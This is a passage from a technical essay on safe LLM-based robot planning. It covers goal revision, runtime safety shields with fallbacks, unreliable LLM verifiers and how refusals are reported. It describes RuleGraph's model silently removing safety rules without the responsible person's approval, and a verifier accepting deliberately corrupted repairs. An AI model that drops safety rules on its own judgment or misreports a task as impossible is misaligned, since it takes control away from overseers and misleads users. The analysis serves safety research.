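A simple formal test can catch the worst revisions by checking whether every trace that achieves the original goal also achieves the new one. If so, the revision has only removed requirements. "Put the mitt on the counter" passes this test. For the lab robot, "take the sample back to storage" fails, because a robot can deliver the sample without taking it back. Returning the sample may be sensible, but it is a different task, so the robot should ask first.

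A reduced goal can pass the test and still cause harm. Suppose the user wants a frozen sample taken out of the freezer and delivered to the lab. If the delivery is infeasible, removing it leaves "take the sample out of the freezer", which would ruin the sample. RuleGraph's prompt covers some of these cases with an instruction to drop clean-up and other follow-up actions when the task they belong to has been removed, but listing every such dependence in advance is hard. The robot should therefore get the user's approval for a reduced goal unless the user has already said that the goal's parts are independent.

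Changes to a safety rule need approval from whoever is responsible for the rule, who may not be the person giving the instruction. The counsellor in the VeriPlan example can choose to see P4 first, but she may not be able to suspend a hospital protocol. In RuleGraph, a language model filters the rules before planning, with no human involved, and removes any that would make a legitimate part of the task impossible. Applied to the lab robot holding the sample, this filter might remove the rule that keeps the robot out of the lab.

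### Stopping a robot that is already moving

All the refusals so far happen before the robot moves, so they leave the world as it was. Once the robot is carrying out a plan, doing nothing may be dangerous, for example on a road crossing or halfway through pouring hot soup. A moving robot also can't stop instantly. At 1.5 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², it needs 1.5² / (2 × 1), or about 1.1 metres, to stop. A system that checks only for a collision in the next step would let it drive at that speed to half a metre from a wall.

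Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, therefore add a condition to every movement. After the part that the robot is about to execute, it must still be able to carry out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified beforehand. This resembles the set W from the discussion of Safety Chip, with a safe stop in place of the completed task. In their system a learned model ranks possible movements, and a fixed program called the shield rejects any that fail this or seven other checks, on collisions and joint limits for example. If the shield rejects them all, the robot has a sequence of four fallbacks:

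1. **Safe stop:** carry out the verified braking manoeuvre.
2. **Recovery:** reverse a short distance to the last state in which some movement passed the checks.
3. **Replanning:** generate more candidate movements, with more variety and over a shorter time.
4. **Human help:** ask a person to take over by remote control, and save the sensor data.

According to the paper, the robot tries these in order until one succeeds. "Success" presumably means that the robot has an acceptable movement again, because the first step, the safe stop, should always work, and the robot would otherwise never try the later ones.

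Braking also deals only with motion. If the robot has put soup on a lit stove, the soup will still burn after the robot stops. A task planner could define states in which it is safe to wait, such as "stove off and gripper empty", and require that at least one stays within reach throughout the plan. The same search over pairs can check this. Recovery is limited too, because a robot can't unpour a liquid, and even backing away from a shelf may be unsafe if somebody has walked behind the robot.

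Zhong and colleagues tested the system in LIBERO-Long, a simulator benchmark of longer manipulation tasks, with 600 runs for each version:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Human interventions | Recoveries | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | not reported | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 63% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 48% | 0% |
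| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 70% | 8% |

The shield clearly reduced collisions, but on its own it left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking to the shield raised success by 7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The combination also beat ranking alone by 3 points, but that difference could be chance.

There is much less evidence for the fallback sequence. The paper calls for separate figures for each of the four steps, but its table gives one combined rate. No tested version had the shield without the fallbacks. The recovery figures can't refer only to the fallback sequence, because the version with ranking alone recovered 48% of the time without using it. Zhong and colleagues also don't explain what counts as a human intervention in a simulator, and they didn't try the system on a real robot. The sequence is a reasonable design, but nobody has yet shown how often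 each step helps a robot recover.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A rejected plan may also be a good one. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, a study of loops with unreliable verifiers, gives an example from a school maths problem. The model's first answer, 75 dollars, was correct, but the verifier, also a language model, accepted it in only four of eight votes, so the loop sent it back for repair. The researchers had deliberately altered the repairing model's copy of the problem, changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", and the new answer was 40 dollars. The verifier saw the unaltered problem and still accepted the wrong answer with six votes. Anyone who saw only the votes would have thought the repair had worked.

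The study's stopping rule compares what another repair might gain with what it might damage. Let b be the probability that the current plan is valid, α the chance that a repair fixes an invalid plan, and β the chance that it breaks a valid one. The expected gain from one more repair is

(1 − b)α − bβ,

so the loop should stop once b reaches α / (α + β). In the normal version of the maths test, α was 0.42 and β was 0.02, and repair was worthwhile until b reached 95%. With the altered problem statements, α was 0.32 and β was 0.79, and the threshold fell to 29%.

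The system estimates b from the votes. In the altered test, 70% of first answers were valid, and the probability of a vote to accept was 0.82 for a valid answer and 0.36 for an invalid one. By Bayes' rule, four votes to accept out of eight give b = 27%, just under the threshold, and five give 75%. After a repair, six give 81%. With these error rates, the rule would have made both mistakes in the example, repairing the correct answer and then accepting the wrong one. The rule improves results over many problems, but it can't correct for misleading votes in a particular case.

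The study also tested a more cautious method for verifiers whose error rates are too hard to estimate. It keeps the earlier answer unless the new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. These are the shares of correct final answers:

| Model and test | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
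| Llama-3-8B, altered | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Both methods lost some of the benefit of repair in the cases where repair worked. When repair did harm, the stopping rule prevented the collapse with Qwen, though its lead over no repair at all could be due to chance. The rule failed with Llama, whose votes barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The collapse after five repairs overstates the danger to robot planners, partly because that version kept rewriting answers after the verifier had accepted them. A normal repair loop stops at the first acceptance. When the Qwen test stopped once most votes accepted the answer, it scored 69.0%, about the same as with no repair. The tests also used small models on maths, code and software tools, not robot planning, and the worst results came from deliberately altered problems.

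The four error rates are still useful for thinking about robots. A model checker gives the same verdict every time on the same inputs, so running it eight times adds no information. Its errors come from those inputs, such as a misread plan or a wrong sensor reading. The robot therefore needs new evidence, such as another camera angle, before it discards a plan that may be fine.

### What to tell the user and what to count

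A refusal message should state what the robot has and hasn't done, what state it is in now, why it stopped, and what would allow it to continue. For the lab robot with the sample in its gripper, that could be:

> The sample has not reached the lab. The robot is holding it in storage. No permitted sequence of actions can complete the delivery, because the robot must sanitise before entering the lab, may not sanitise while holding the sample, and cannot put the sample down. If someone puts the sample back on the shelf, the robot can sanitise and then deliver it.

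If the budget had run out without a search, the accurate message would be "No valid plan found in ten attempts. The task may still be possible." The difference matters because a user who believes a task is impossible may relax a rule, as in the hospital example, or do something dangerous by hand.

Published results often combine outcomes that a reader would need to see separately. In RuleGraph's mixed set, for instance, 16 of the 97 instructions ended neither in harm nor in a correct result. Some may have been needless refusals and some incomplete plans, but the paper gives only the total. A useful report would include at least these rates:

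| Rate | Out of |
|---|---|
| tasks completed within the rules | feasible tasks |
| wrong refusals | feasible tasks |
| plans accepted anyway | infeasible tasks |
| correct claims of impossibility | all claims of impossibility |
| stops for each of the four reasons | all runs without an accepted plan |
| revised goals that the user approved | all revised goals |
| each fallback step reached, and how it ended | all executions |

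A search or an expert should assign the labels "feasible" and "infeasible", because a language model's judgement is part of what is being tested.

Samani and Atkeson recommend reporting how often the verifier accepts invalid plans separately from how often it rejects valid ones. In the Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4 judged 61 of 100 plans correctly, but that total doesn't show that it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones. A robot that relied on it would rarely refuse a good plan, but it would carry out most of the bad ones.
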